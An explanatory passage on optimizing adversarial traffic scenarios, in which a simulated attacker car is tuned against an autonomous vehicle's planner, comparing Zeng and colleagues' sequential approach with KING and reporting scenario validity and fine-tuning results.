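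Each requirement is allowed to change the motion of only one designated car. In a joint optimization, a requirement that the ego vehicle stay safe can also push the attacker away and cancel the attack. Zeng and colleagues prevent this by first optimizing the attacker while the ego vehicle keeps its original motion. They then hold the attack fixed and compute the ego vehicle's response, which is allowed to begin only once the attack is visible.

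KING does the opposite, rerunning the planner after every update. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, an attacker optimized against a responding ego vehicle chases it, cuts in and brakes to a stop. A tester looking for a planner's failures may want an attacker that adapts like this. For training data, a fixed attack with a reasonable response is more useful, because the response serves as the label.

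Zeng and colleagues count a scenario as valid if the intended conflict occurs and the ego vehicle has a legitimate way to avoid the attack, and they judge this independently of the specification. One set of parameters produced valid scenarios at a rate 0.14 higher than a weighted cost tuned separately for each scenario type. Validity does not measure human plausibility, which depends on how ordinary the original traffic was and how little the optimizer had to change it.

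Fine-tuning on the scenarios also lowered a learned planner's failure rate in critical situations. The size of the reduction depended on the label's time headway to the car in front, not on which generator produced the scenario.
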